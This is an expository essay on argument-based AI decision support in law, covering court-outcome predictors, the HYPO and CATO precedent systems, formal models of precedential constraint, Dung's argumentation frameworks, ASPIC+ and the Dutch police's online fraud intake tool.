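# Argument-based decision support in law that leaves the decision to human experts

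## Why an assistant would argue instead of answer

An argument assistant is software that presents arguments for and against the possible outcomes of a legal dispute to the expert who has to decide it. The expert may be a judge, a lawyer or a benefits official, and is responsible for the decision. Most decision software instead issues a recommendation, which is a single proposed outcome, with or without reasons. For a doubtful benefit application, such software displays "reject", while an argument assistant displays the grounds for rejecting and for accepting the application and lets the official choose.

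Research in artificial intelligence and law began in the 1970s. Researchers long had to write legal knowledge into their systems by hand, and mainly small, specialised systems reached practice. Language models, which are trained on text to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, removed much of that labour. On request, they will write a fluent argument for either side of a legal claim. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* (2026) describes pilots and live deployments of language models to support judicial and administrative decisions in several jurisdictions.

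### What makes legal reasoning hard to automate

Some legal work suits computers well. *Can Computers Argue Like a Lawyer?*, Henry Prakken's (2024) inaugural address at Utrecht University, cites Dutch research from the 1980s and 1990s in which more than half of social assistance decisions had at least one legal defect. Officials were losing track of conditions, amounts and time limits, which software avoids by applying the rules mechanically. *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?* (Prakken, 2024) cites a comparison in which 34 of 50 cases contained errors before an office introduced a system called Tessec, and 18 of 50 did afterwards. The sample is small, but the drop in errors is unsurprising.

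The difficulty starts when the words of a rule can no longer simply be checked and have to be interpreted. *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) illustrates this with the British Theft Act of 1968. A thief is someone who "dishonestly appropriates property belonging to another", intending to keep it from the owner permanently. The Act defines each of these terms, but the definitions contain further terms that need interpreting. Eventually the legislation gives no further definition, and a court has to decide what the words mean in the case before it.

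Rules also have exceptions, and nobody can list them all beforehand. Legal conclusions are therefore defeasible, which means they hold unless an exception or a stronger counterargument appears. Earlier decisions help, because courts try to treat like cases alike. British and American courts have a formal duty to follow certain precedents, and continental courts usually respect precedents without such a duty. But a new case can resemble two precedents that had different outcomes, and then someone has to argue which resemblance matters. The law can also change when a landmark ruling introduces a consideration absent from earlier cases, as happened when the US Supreme Court created the "automobile exception" to the constitutional limits on searches.

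The losing party is also entitled to know why they lost. Reasons may persuade them that the decision was right, and if not, give them something to appeal against. Reasons also let the public check what courts do. A program that always named the right winner but gave no reasons would not meet these needs.

### A late application and a sick child

Prakken's address gives a short example, the first half of which comes from Van Eck's 2018 dissertation on automated decisions in Dutch government. A law declared late applications for benefits inadmissible unless the applicant had a "reasonable excuse". The people who built the software needed something a computer could test, so they decided that applicants up to seven days late had a reasonable excuse and anyone later did not.

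The seven-day rule is easy to apply and treats everyone identically, but it accepts an applicant who forgot for six days and rejects one who spent eight days in hospital. The legislature had written no such rule, and it was not the designers' place to choose one, since the judge ultimately decides how to interpret a statute and will often look at the circumstances. An official who sees that the result is wrong can ignore the software, but it cannot help her explain why she should.

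Prakken then adds two hypothetical cases. In the first, a judge accepted a late application because the applicant had been ill. In the second, another application arrives late, and the applicant's excuse is that his child was ill. The question is whether the earlier decision covers this excuse too.

In argumentation research, an argument consists of premises, a conclusion and a step from the premises to the conclusion. The applicant might argue that a judge excused a delay caused by illness, that illness caused this delay too, and that this applicant therefore has a reasonable excuse. The agency could attack this argument by answering that the first applicant was incapacitated, whereas the parent of a sick child can still fill in a form. The applicant could support the original argument by adding that the law should protect family life as well as health. Prakken describes the underlying conflict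 of interests as the applicant's health or family life against the agency's interest in processing applications efficiently.

The official still has to decide for herself, but she now knows what the decision depends on, which she couldn't have learned from the number seven. She also has most of the material for a letter to whichever side loses.

### The Strasbourg predictors

Around 2016, public attention was on a different idea of legal AI, predicting how courts would decide. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) describes a program trained on 584 cases from the court in Strasbourg, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The cases concerned torture and degrading treatment, fair trial, and private and family life. Half had ended in a finding of a violation and half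 had not, so random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The program counted frequent words and short word sequences, learned which were associated with each outcome, and classified 79% of the cases correctly.

*AI predicts outcomes of human rights trials* (2016), a news report on the study, says the researchers did not see AI replacing judges or lawyers. They suggested using it to spot patterns and to find the cases most likely to involve violations, but the *Daily Telegraph* wrote of an artificially intelligent "judge" that could weigh moral considerations. The researchers also acknowledged a weakness in their data. They had no access to the applications and briefs that reach the court before it rules, so they used text from the published judgments, minus the part that announces the outcome. The court writes the account of the facts in a judgment, and may shape it to fit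 the result.

*Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling, 2020), a follow-up study, tested such a program on nine articles of the Convention. With the court's legal reasoning removed from the input, the program reached an average accuracy of 75%. The three phrases that pointed most strongly to a violation were "district prosecution office", "the district prosecutor" and "the first applicant", none of which a lawyer could use as an argument in a pleading. Given only the judges' surnames, the program still reached 65%. Accuracy fell to between 58% and 68% when it was trained only on cases older than the ones it had to predict, as a real forecast requires.

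In *The legal prediction industry*, Bex and Prakken (2020) point out that the court finds a violation in about 76% of cases, so always guessing "violation" would be more accurate than the program, which scored 75%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers had trained the program on equal numbers of both outcomes and, as Bex and Prakken concede in a note, the constant guesser never recognises a case without a violation. The program had learned something, but nothing that was of use as a reason.

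More data brought limited gains. *The Judge Variable* (2025), which reviews this research, reports that neural networks reached up to 82% on 11,000 Strasbourg cases, but that later studies with 20,000 cases and newer models had more modest results.

JURI Says, a public website from the University of Groningen, was a fairer test. Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues (2020) fed it only the summaries that the court sends to the accused state early in the proceedings, often years before judgment. The system retrained itself every month and predicted the following month's decisions. *JURI SAYS* (2020) reported 75% accuracy, and the university's launch announcement, *Computer predicts court decisions* (2020), gave 73% for the preceding year. But when Collenette and colleagues checked the site in July 2022, its accuracy was 59.1% since it began running and 55.9% for the last year. Monthly accuracy had ranged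 from 48.9% to 87.2%.

Collenette and colleagues blame the use of old cases to predict new ones in a field that keeps changing. That is plausible, though monthly retraining should have reduced the effect. The input may also be a cause. *JURI SAYS*, a review by the Brussels research project COHUBICOL, notes that the system receives the applicant's account of the case but never the state's. It also reports that the system's makers firmly oppose using such predictions to decide cases.

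Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers that claim to predict court decisions and found that only 12 used information available before the judgment. In an experiment they describe, the best model scored 0.92 on facts from final judgments but 0.64 on facts from before the decision, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Predicting a decision and justifying one

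Bex and Prakken's main objection does not depend on accuracy, so it would still apply if the scores rose to 95%, as they may with current language models. The objection is that judges decide cases and justify their decisions on legal grounds, rather than forecasting their own rulings.

Their example is a criminal judge who thinks it relevant that the defendant would lose his job if he went to prison. Unemployment correlates with where people live, so addresses will help a predictor forecast sentences. But if the judge used addresses to justify the sentences, one defendant would be told that he is going to prison because he lives in the Bronx, and his accomplice that he is getting a conditional sentence because he lives on the Upper East Side. Those reasons would be outrageous even if both forecasts were correct.

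Bex and Prakken (2021) argue in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* that programs that predict judges' decisions differ from programs that help doctors recognise skin cancer, though people who want judges to consult predictors sometimes compare the two. A skin cancer program performs the same task as the doctor, and a microscope can show which of them was right. A legal predictor is more like a program that predicts the doctor's diagnosis, which would count as correct whenever it matched the diagnosis, even if the doctor was wrong. Bex and Prakken don't have this objection to software that estimates a fact the judge needs, such as the risk that an offender will reoffend, because later events can show whether the estimate was right.

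A subtler argument for predictors is that the predicted outcome is the normal one, and a judge should depart from it only for special reasons. One Dutch judge said in 2018 that judges would soon have to explain such departures. Bex and Prakken answer with the example of an urn that holds 80% red balls and 20% blue. If you know only that, you should expect to draw red. But if you learn that someone put the red balls in first, laid the blue ones on top and never shook the urn, you should expect the ball you take from the top to be blue. Likewise, a judge who has read the file knows things about the case that the success rate on past cases leaves out. One could compute separate rates for narrower classes of case, but the classes soon become too small to give reliable rates, and choosing the features that define them requires legal analysis.

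This seems right as an argument against making the prediction a default. Bex and Prakken go further and hold that a bare prediction gives a judge no useful information at all, and there they may overreach. A judge who learns that a good predictor expected the opposite result might sensibly reread the file, much as she might after a colleague frowned at her draft. The colleague, however, can say what is wrong with the draft. Asked the same question, the Strasbourg program could offer "the district prosecutor". Later researchers have tried to extract better reasons from newer predictors of the same court, and the title that Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, chose for their study gives the lawyers' verdict. (Some older predictors did give recognisable legal reasons, because they worked from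 factors, recurring types of fact that favour one side.)

The objection is much weaker for people who do not have to justify a ruling, as Bex and Prakken say. A company that is often in court saves money if a program estimates its chances slightly better than its own staff do, and it does not have to explain why it settled. Scholars can use predictors to find improper influences on rulings, such as a judge's politics or a court that is harsher than its neighbours. The 65% from judges' surnames is a finding of this sort, although a judge from the accused state always sits on the case, so the names may partly stand for countries. Litigants get only limited benefit from JURI Says, because the summaries it relies on appear only after the court has taken up an application. That is too late for someone deciding whether to apply, but early enough for someone deciding whether to settle.

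### The sparring partner

To help the judge, Prakken proposes a computer that serves as a "sparring partner" against which lawyers test their thoughts about a case, an idea he traces to Kevin Ashley's work of 1990. It would suggest arguments about what a rule means or what the evidence proves, compare them, and find the weak spots. An official inclined to reject the late application would see the best argument for the parent and find out whether her own reasoning holds up against it.

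Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, make the general case for this approach. They argue that law is defeasible, open to challenge and full of value judgments, and that a structure of arguments and counterarguments can represent these features but a score cannot. Their case rests on principle, and they list testing in actual courts among the work still to do.

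In 2018 Prakken predicted that the dream could soon come true by combining hand-built models of legal argument with software that reads text. When ChatGPT arrived and wrote the arguments directly, he was impressed but wary. In 2024 he judged language models unfit for substantive legal reasoning where serious interests are at stake, and would trust them only with linguistic work such as translation and summaries. He based that judgment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Later models are far more capable, so it needs checking against newer evidence, but the questions behind it are still relevant.

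One question is whether the argument is good. The precedent about the sick applicant has to exist and say what the assistant reports, and the step from a sick applicant to a sick child has to withstand the agency's reply. The other question is whether the person still decides. A busy official may adopt whichever side reads better and sign. She can do that as easily with a sound argument as with a bad one, so improving the arguments does not by itself ensure that she makes the decision.

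## Arguing from precedents

The step from a sick applicant to a sick child is an argument from precedent. The two cases are alike, so they should have the same outcome. The most influential program for building such arguments is HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented in 1987. It dealt with American trade secrets law, under which a business can sue someone who obtained its confidential information by improper means or used it in breach of confidence. The plaintiff must show that the information was valuable and that it made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Defendants typically answer that they developed the information themselves or could have found it elsewhere.

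*Precedential Constraint* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2021) describes HYPO and its successor CATO as early argument assistants that did not try to choose the winning side.

### HYPO's three steps

Cases that lawyers consider alike may have little in common on the surface. Courts have treated a coffee urn and an elevator as relevantly similar to a car because all three had hidden dangers. HYPO therefore compared cases along dimensions, which are legally relevant aspects that can make a case stronger or weaker for one side. One dimension was the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff had disclosed the secret. Another was the plaintiff's security measures, graded on eight levels from minimal precautions to confidentiality agreements with employees. HYPO had 13 dimensions and 33 past cases, and usually only four or five dimensions applied to a case.

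For a new dispute, the program generated a three-step exchange of arguments. In *USM v. Marson Fastener*, for example, it first cited *Space Aero v. Darling* for the plaintiff, a case that a plaintiff had won and that shared three dimensions with the new one. The defendant's response distinguished that precedent on the ground that USM, unlike the plaintiff in *Space Aero*, had disclosed secrets to outsiders. It also cited counterexamples, including *Automated Systems*, which a defendant had won. In rebuttal, the plaintiff could distinguish the counterexamples, stress the strong points of its own case, or cite a case that a plaintiff had won despite the same weakness.

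HYPO compared precedents by which dimensions they shared with the new case, not how many. One precedent was closer than another only if it shared every dimension the other did and at least one more. *Automated Systems* shared only two dimensions with the new case, but *Space Aero* lacked one of them, so neither was closer and HYPO showed the user both.

### How CATO plays a distinction up or down

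Vincent Aleven developed CATO with Ashley in the 1990s to teach law students how to distinguish cases. It replaced dimensions with 26 factors, each of which is either present or absent and always favours the same side. For example, "the plaintiff took security measures" favours the plaintiff, and "the plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders" favours the defendant. Researchers still use factors to represent cases. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), a study of language models, defines a case as a set of factors plus the winning party.

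A program can easily list the differences between two sets of factors, but only some of those differences help the side that wants to distinguish a precedent. Suppose the plaintiff cites a case that an earlier plaintiff won. The defendant can point out that the earlier plaintiff had a favourable factor that the current plaintiff lacks, or that the new case contains a factor for the defendant that the precedent lacked. All other differences make the new case stronger for the plaintiff, so the defendant will omit them and the plaintiff will raise them in the rebuttal.

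CATO also grouped its factors under more abstract ones, which let it argue about how much a distinction between cases matters. Suppose the earlier defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement and the present one signed nothing. The plaintiff can downplay this distinction if the present defendant knew that the information was confidential, since that also suggests a confidential relationship. If nothing else in the new case suggests one, the defendant can emphasize the distinction. Factors may also offset each other. Disclosure to outsiders hurts the plaintiff less if the outsiders promised to keep the secret, though such promises may help little once the plaintiff has disclosed it in a public forum.

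CATO did not calculate whether the remaining differences justified a different outcome. The user had to decide that.

### When a precedent settles a new case

Precedent should sometimes leave a judge little to decide. If a plaintiff won an earlier case, and every difference between the cases makes the new plaintiff's case stronger, a judge who rules against her contradicts the earlier court. The philosopher John Horty turned this idea into a formal rule called the reason model, which requires a decision to be consistent with how earlier courts weighed the reasons on each side (*A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, Horty and Bench-Capon, 2012).

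Take a precedent that the plaintiff won. Let P be the factors for the plaintiff and D the factors for the defendant. Let R be the part of P that the court gave as its reason, so that R ⊆ P. By ruling for the plaintiff, the court gave R priority over D:

D < R

Now let P′ and D′ be the plaintiff's and defendant's factors in a new case. The precedent forces a decision for the plaintiff if

R ⊆ P′ and D′ ⊆ D

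For a precedent that the plaintiff won to force the same outcome in a new case, the new case must contain every factor in the court's reason, and the new defendant must have no factor that the earlier defendant lacked. The same rule applies with the sides reversed when the defendant won. As long as the precedents are consistent with each other, the outcome of a new case is forced only if the case meets both conditions for at least one precedent.

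If the judge ruled for the defendant anyway and gave some factors S from D′ as her reason, she would be ranking P′ below S. But S is also part of D, and P′ contains all of R, so her ruling would contradict the precedent, which already ranks S below P′.

A more cautious version, the result model, sets R equal to P. This removes the need to work out which factors the court relied on, but the precedent applies only if the new plaintiff has every favourable factor that the old one had, and few cases match that closely. CATO has thirteen factors for each side, which allow 67,108,864 combinations of plaintiff and defendant factors, and courts will never decide more than a tiny fraction of them.

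Precedents can also conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one precedent requires a ruling for the plaintiff and another a ruling for the defendant in the same new case. An assistant should then show both precedents and let the judge decide which to follow, perhaps by preferring the later one or the one from a higher court.

### A cocktail and two hot sauces

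A standard example in this research is *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, decided by the Alabama Court of Civil Appeals in 1987. Tony Mason served a drink made with Jack Daniel's whiskey, called Lynchburg Lemonade, at his restaurant. A sales representative of the distillery learned the recipe there in 1982, and about a year later the company was developing a national promotion for the drink. Mason sued for $13,276,335, and the jury found in his favour but awarded him one dollar.

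On appeal, the distillery argued that the recipe had never been a trade secret. Mason had shared the recipe only with his bartenders, instructed them not to repeat it, and had the drink mixed out of the customers' sight. But a defence witness testified that he could reproduce the drink after tasting it. The court called this evidence "a strong factor" against Mason, but held that it did not by itself rule out a trade secret. Other courts had protected information that competitors could easily duplicate.

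On the question of whether the recipe was a trade secret, the case can be written as

P = {security measures, unique product}
D = {easy to copy}
R = {security measures}

so the precedent gives {easy to copy} < {security measures}. The choice of R is debatable. Bench-Capon and Atkinson first treat the drink's uniqueness as the reason that prevailed, but add in a note that the court seems to have relied on the security measures. Collenette and colleagues also read the case in the second way, which fits the opinion better.

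In a hypothetical new case, a cook sells an unusual hot sauce and tells the recipe only to her kitchen staff, who sign agreements not to disclose it. One of them leaves and starts selling the same sauce, and his expert shows that a good cook can reproduce it after tasting it. Here P′ = {security measures, unique product, agreement not to disclose} and D′ = {easy to copy}. Both conditions hold, so *Mason* forces the conclusion that the recipe is a trade secret.

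In another invented case everything is the same, except that the cook also gave the recipe to three suppliers without asking them to keep it secret. D′ is now {easy to copy, disclosed to outsiders}. The disclosure to suppliers is not in D, so the former employee can distinguish *Mason*. An assistant might display the two cases like this:

| | Recipe known only to staff | Recipe also given to suppliers |
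|---|---|---|
| Argument for the cook | In *Mason*, security measures outweighed ease of copying. | In *Mason*, security measures outweighed ease of copying. |
| Reply for the former employee | The listed factors offer no distinction. | Mason had not given his recipe to suppliers. |
| Rebuttal for the cook | None needed. | The former employee had signed an agreement. Mason had no such agreement. |
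| Effect of the precedent | It settles the point for the cook. | It allows either outcome. |
| Question for the judge | Are the factors right, and was security the court's reason? | Does telling three suppliers undo the cook's precautions? |

If the judge rules for the former employee in the supplier case, her decision creates a new priority that will constrain later judges.

Even the settled case depends on how someone has read the precedent. If the sauce were not unusual, the reason model would still force the result, but the result model would not, because Mason's drink counted as unique. A bigger problem, which a good lawyer for the former employee would raise, is that the Alabama court found only that Mason had produced a "scintilla" of evidence for a trade secret, which under Alabama law was enough to leave the question to a jury. It did not find that his precautions outweighed the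 ease of copying. The formal version therefore records a firmer preference than the opinion contains, and an official who saw only the factors would not know this. An assistant should show the passage behind each priority next to the argument.

Another difficulty arises if the suppliers had promised secrecy. *Televation v. Saindon*, an Illinois case, supports the cook because the court accepted restrictions on disclosure as a sufficient effort to protect the secret. But neither *Mason* nor *Televation* forces the result if each supplies only its own priority, even though the first seems to answer the point about copying and the second the point about disclosure. The defendant can distinguish *Mason* by pointing to the disclosure, and a precedent about disclosure by pointing to the ease of copying.

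Bench-Capon and Atkinson solve this by comparing cases one legal issue at a time. Whether the information was valuable is one issue, and whether the plaintiff maintained secrecy is another, so a difference between cases on one issue no longer prevents a precedent from being used on the other. They cite an earlier system organised by issues that produced a prediction, correct or not, in 99.5% of cases, against 73.1% for a system that compared whole cases. Dividing a dispute into issues takes legal judgment. In the division that Bench-Capon and Atkinson use, security measures belong to secrecy and ease of copying belongs to value, so the two are never weighed against each other, although the court in *Mason* did weigh them. They acknowledge the problem and suggest that merging the two issues might be better.

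### What the expert has to judge

The rule takes the factors as given, but the parties often dispute whether a factor is present. In *Technicon v. Curtis 1000*, more than two thousand hours of work had not produced a fully functional product, and the court held that the secret was not readily ascertainable. Mason's drink could allegedly be copied after one tasting. A sauce that a chemist can reproduce in three weeks falls between these two cases, and the judge has to decide whether "easy to copy" applies.

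Precedents can narrow this choice too. Suppose the question is whether someone has lived abroad long enough to change their tax residence, and an earlier judge accepted 18 months. If only the result counts, the precedent covers absences of at least 18 months. If the judge gave "more than a year" as the reason, it also covers 14 months.

The formal rule handles new factors less well. A judge may depart from a precedent if the new case contains a factor that was absent from the precedent and favours the side that lost it, even if that factor is trivial. The reason model does not measure how important a factor is, so someone has to decide whether the difference deserves any weight.

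Old cases may also look different once courts have recognised a new factor. The decision that created the automobile exception did not discuss privacy, which later courts treated as important. Bench-Capon and Atkinson argue that a factor missing from an opinion played no role in the decision and can safely count as absent. This seems fine for reconstructing the old decision, but it is riskier when a program compares the old case with a new one, because the program cannot distinguish a court that found no privacy interest from one that never considered privacy.

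Finally, a judge may have to explain why one set of factors should prevail over another. Protecting the cook's recipe rewards businesses that guard their secrets and discourages employees from breaking promises, while refusing protection leaves competitors free to use what they could easily have worked out. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed linking factors to social values like these, inferring from past decisions which values courts preferred, and applying those preferences to combinations of factors that no court has considered. In the supplier case, a judge concerned mainly with diligence might rule against the careless cook, while one concerned mainly with broken promises might rule for her. A program can present both justifications. However, preferences among values vary by place and change over time, so a ranking inferred from old cases may no longer be right.

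Collenette and colleagues accept that their models cannot capture every nuance of legal reasoning, so they want a legally qualified user to check the arguments.

### The trouble with factor lists

The main practical objection is that someone has to read every opinion, draw up a list of factors and decide which ones each case contains. The teaching program CATO had a collection of 148 cases, which took a lot of work to prepare but would be very few for a working lawyer. Each new area of law needs its own list, and a new ruling may require changes to an existing one.

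The lists also lose information because they record each factor as either present or absent. "Easy to copy" is a matter of degree, since with enough time and skill somebody can copy almost anything. Some precedents do not rank factors. In *Lemon v. Kurtzman*, a 1971 case about public money for religious schools, the US Supreme Court set out a three-part test, and later courts used that test rather than the balance of facts in the case.

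Whether a precedent settles a case can depend on how detailed the factors are. Bench-Capon's *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint* discusses a finding by Canavotto and Horty that a precedent may settle a case described with abstract factors but leave it open when the description uses only basic ones, and vice versa. Bench-Capon would use abstract factors to explain the reasoning, but not to decide whether a precedent binds. This convention is reasonable, but the expert should know that the assistant is following it.

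### Leaving past cases as text

Language models can take over some of this work by finding factors in documents or writing the three-step arguments themselves. In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) instead left the past cases as ordinary text and gave only the new case as a list of factors. A separate language model agent reads each past case and judges whether the list covers everything relevant in it. If it does, the agent picks out the factors that the two cases share; otherwise, it sets the past case aside.

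A conventional program then does the reasoning. It starts from a default outcome, which a relevant past case with the opposite outcome can attack. A more detailed past case can attack a less detailed one that ended differently. Suppose a bank once rejected a credit card applicant with a limited credit history, and approved another who had a limited history and a low income but a long, stable employment record. A new applicant has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank. The new applicant lacks the employment record, so the approval is irrelevant and the program follows the earlier rejection.

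The good relationship has no effect here because no past case mentions it. Under Horty's rule, it would be a new factor in the applicant's favour, and the official would be free to approve. This method can therefore settle a case that the reason model would leave to the expert.

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tested the method on invented credit card applications with up to ten factors. Each of the 50 test sets contained ten past cases and five new ones. For comparison, they put all the past cases and the new case into a single prompt, with or without instructions on how to argue. The table gives the share of correct answers with GPT-4o, first with rejection as the default, then with approval.

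| Factors in the new case | Single prompt | Single prompt with instructions | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.64 / 0.54 | 0.24 / 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.46 / 0.62 | 0.52 / 0.48 | 0.74 / 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.18 / 0.80 | 0.28 / 0.44 | 0.98 / 0.96 |

The other model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, showed a similar pattern. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that formal reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows. However, much of the improvement may reflect the models' bias towards answering "relevant" rather than better reasoning. That answer is always right when the new case has all ten factors, because it then covers every past case. With six factors, only about 6% of possible past cases are relevant, and the agents accepted far too many. Real precedents nearly always contain a factor that the new case lacks, so the top row is probably the better guide to legal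 use. Even when a past case was relevant, the models extracted its factors correctly only about 80% of the time.

In this experiment, an answer counts as correct only if it matches what the formal method would have produced from perfect factor lists. A single unanswered past case with the opposite outcome overturns the method's default decision, so the same application can succeed or fail depending on which default the program starts with. The single-prompt models sometimes just counted the points for and against the applicant, which many bank officials would find sensible but which could count as wrong here. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and newer ones may read the cases much better.

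*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) examined how six Claude and GPT models decide requests under written rules when they also see similar past cases. When the past cases came without their outcomes, all six models approved fewer requests after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial. An argument from precedent should have the opposite effect. Perhaps an ordinary request looks weak next to a strong one. Whatever the cause, a past case can influence a model's answer without serving as a reason for it. This is easier to detect when the program has to state which factors the cases share and how they differ.

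## Rules, exceptions and working out which arguments stand

HYPO could generate an argument, a response and a rebuttal, but it left the user to work out which of them survived. That is easy with three arguments, but a real dispute may involve dozens, some of which attack the attackers of others, so a systematic method helps. Most research on the problem builds on a method that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995.

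### Dung's framework

A Dung framework consists only of a set of arguments, Args, and an attack relation between them, written a → b when argument a attacks argument b. Once somebody has decided which arguments attack which, the arguments' content and authors no longer matter.

Dung defined several ways to select arguments that can stand together. The most cautious one produces the grounded set, in three steps:

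1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Ignore the rejected arguments and repeat the first two steps until nothing changes.

An argument is acceptable if it survives all attacks under a stated formal rule. Arguments that the procedure neither accepts nor rejects are undecided.

The same procedure can be written as a function. Let Def(S) be all the arguments that a set S defends, which means that S attacks each of their attackers:

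Def(S) = {a ∈ Args : for every b → a there is a c ∈ S with c → b}

Def(∅) contains exactly the arguments that nothing attacks. Applying Def to that set adds the arguments the set defends. If there are finitely many arguments, repeating this step eventually adds nothing new, and the result is the grounded set, the smallest S for which Def(S) = S.

The late benefit application can serve as an example, with some invented facts about the parent of the sick child.

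| | Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | The application was late, so it is inadmissible. | – |
| B | Illness caused the delay, and a judge has accepted illness as a reasonable excuse, so the application is admissible. | A |
| C | That judge excused an applicant who was incapacitated. The parent of a sick child can still fill in a form. | B |
| D | This parent could not, because he was at his child's bedside in a foreign hospital until after the deadline. | C |

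Nothing attacks D, so the procedure accepts it and rejects C. That removes B's only attacker, so the procedure accepts B and rejects A. The grounded set is {B, D}, and the application is admissible.

Now the agency obtains a letter in which the hospital states that it discharged the child two weeks before the deadline. The letter supports a fifth argument, E, which attacks D. The procedure accepts E, rejects D, accepts C, rejects B and accepts A. The grounded set is therefore {A, C, E}, and the application is inadmissible. The letter concerns only the dates of a hospital stay, but it changes the status of all four original arguments.

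The official can now see that the outcome depends on the letter, and she may want to check that it is genuine. The procedure can't do this for her. An argument is acceptable if no listed objection defeats it, but it may still be false. Leaving out an argument can be as harmful as including a false one. If nobody had thought of D, the parent would have lost even without the letter.

### When the procedure does not decide

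Suppose instead that both sides agree on the facts and disagree about the law. Arguments A and B remain, and two new ones replace the others:

- N, the narrow reading: only something that made filing impossible is a reasonable excuse, because the agency has to process applications efficiently.
- W, the wide reading: any emergency that a responsible parent would put first is a reasonable excuse, because the law should protect family life.

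N and W attack each other. N also attacks B, which still attacks A. Every argument now has an attacker, so the procedure has no argument to start from and leaves all four undecided.

This is useful to a judge because it shows her the one question of law she has to settle. If she adopts the wide reading, N falls, B stands and the application is admissible; if she adopts the narrow reading, B falls and A stands. A program that had to choose the winning argument would have settled that question for her, much as the designers of the seven-day rule did.

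Dung's less cautious methods would list {N, A} and {W, B} as two coherent positions, which an assistant could display side by side. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, edited by Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues (2023), includes a chapter in which Daphne Odekerken, a researcher with the Dutch police, explains that the police prefer the grounded set because its scepticism suits an investigation. Caution has a price, however. In a dispute full of mutual attacks, the grounded set may be empty, and an official with sixty files to get through may not find that much help. (Other researchers give arguments numerical strengths, so that an attack can weaken an argument without defeating it.)

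### ASPIC+ and the inside of an argument

Dung's framework doesn't specify why B attacks A and not the other way round, so a person has to supply the attacks or a program has to derive them from what the arguments contain. ASPIC+, a formal system that Prakken helped to develop, derives them. It builds arguments from premises and two kinds of rule: strict rules, which have no exceptions, and defeasible rules, whose premises are normally sufficient for their conclusions. The second kind suits most legal rules.

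Arguments built in this way are open to three kinds of attack, and the example contains all of them:

- Undermining attacks a premise. The hospital letter undermines D, which assumes that the child was still in hospital at the deadline.
- Rebutting attacks a defeasible conclusion by arguing for the opposite. B rebuts A, since one concludes that the application is admissible and the other that it is not.
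- Undercutting attacks the step from premises to conclusion. C accepts that the child was ill and that a judge once excused an ill applicant, but denies that the one case supports the other.

Two arguments with opposite conclusions ordinarily rebut each other, so A would attack B as well. Here only B's attack succeeds, because the rule about reasonable excuses is an exception to the rule about late applications and has priority over it. Without a priority, the two arguments would attack each other and remain undecided, like N and W. An undercutting attack succeeds without a priority. Lawyers have general principles for setting priorities, for instance that a later law prevails over an earlier one, or a specific rule over a general one. These principles can conflict, as when an older rule is more specific. Prakken notes that the logic can represent arguments about which argument is stronger,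 on legal, ethical or social grounds.

An attack can also target one part of a longer argument. In her doctoral thesis, *Arguing with incomplete information*, Odekerken (2024) gives the example of John, who pays for a bicycle online and is still waiting for it three days later. He argues that he will probably never receive it, that the seller's tracking code may be fake, and that he is therefore a victim of fraud. A police officer replies that the postal company is on strike, so the bicycle may still arrive. The reply attacks only the claim that John will receive nothing, but his argument for fraud depends on that claim, so it fails too.

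### The Dutch police's fraud intake tool

John's story comes from work on a tool that the Dutch police have offered on their website since September 2019. Security Management's *Hulp bij onlineaangifte internetoplichting*, an article on the launch, quotes a police official who put the number of reports about fraud in online buying and selling at 42,000 a year. Employees who studied these reports found no criminal offence in about 10,000 of them. The old web form also did not collect some relevant facts, so analysts often had to contact people with further questions.

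Someone who wants to report a fraud first describes what happened in their own words. In Odekerken's invented example, the buyer found a PlayStation on eBay, agreed that the seller would send it from Aberdeen, and has waited two weeks for it. The program searches the text for patterns of words that indicate particular facts, such as "the complainant paid" or "the product was not delivered". Odekerken's team had tried machine learning for this step before choosing the simpler patterns. The buyer can then correct any mistakes on a separate screen.

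From these facts, the tool builds arguments in ASPIC+. The main rule comes from Article 326 of the Dutch Criminal Code, which defines fraud as misleading someone through false contact details, deceptive tricks or an accumulation of lies. More specific rules connect these terms to facts that a citizen can report. In Odekerken's simplified version, a fake tracking code or a fake payment counts as a deceptive trick, and a deceptive trick supports a conclusion of fraud if the buyer paid and received nothing. Other rules produce counterarguments; for example, a shop's recognised quality mark counts against fraud. The full system can build up to 126 arguments from its 43 rules and can ask about 15 facts. Its conclusions concern seven possible follow-up actions, including accepting the complaint, consulting a human expert, and treating the matter as a civil dispute.

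The buyer in the example forgot to mention whether he had paid. The program checks whether any answer he could still give would change the advice. If so, it presents the highest-priority question among those that could matter. Once no possible answer would make a difference, the program stops presenting questions. Odekerken calls the conclusion "stable" at that point. With no facts entered, there are 5,443,200 possible combinations of later answers, too many to try one by one after every reply. Odekerken's method estimates stability without trying them all and took 1.7 milliseconds on average in her test.

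This is a sensible way to question people. Unlike a fixed form, the tool can leave out a question about a fake proof of delivery if the buyer never ordered a package. But a stable conclusion is final only for the facts and rules in the system. If the buyer knows something important that none of the 15 facts covers, the tool will stop without asking about it.

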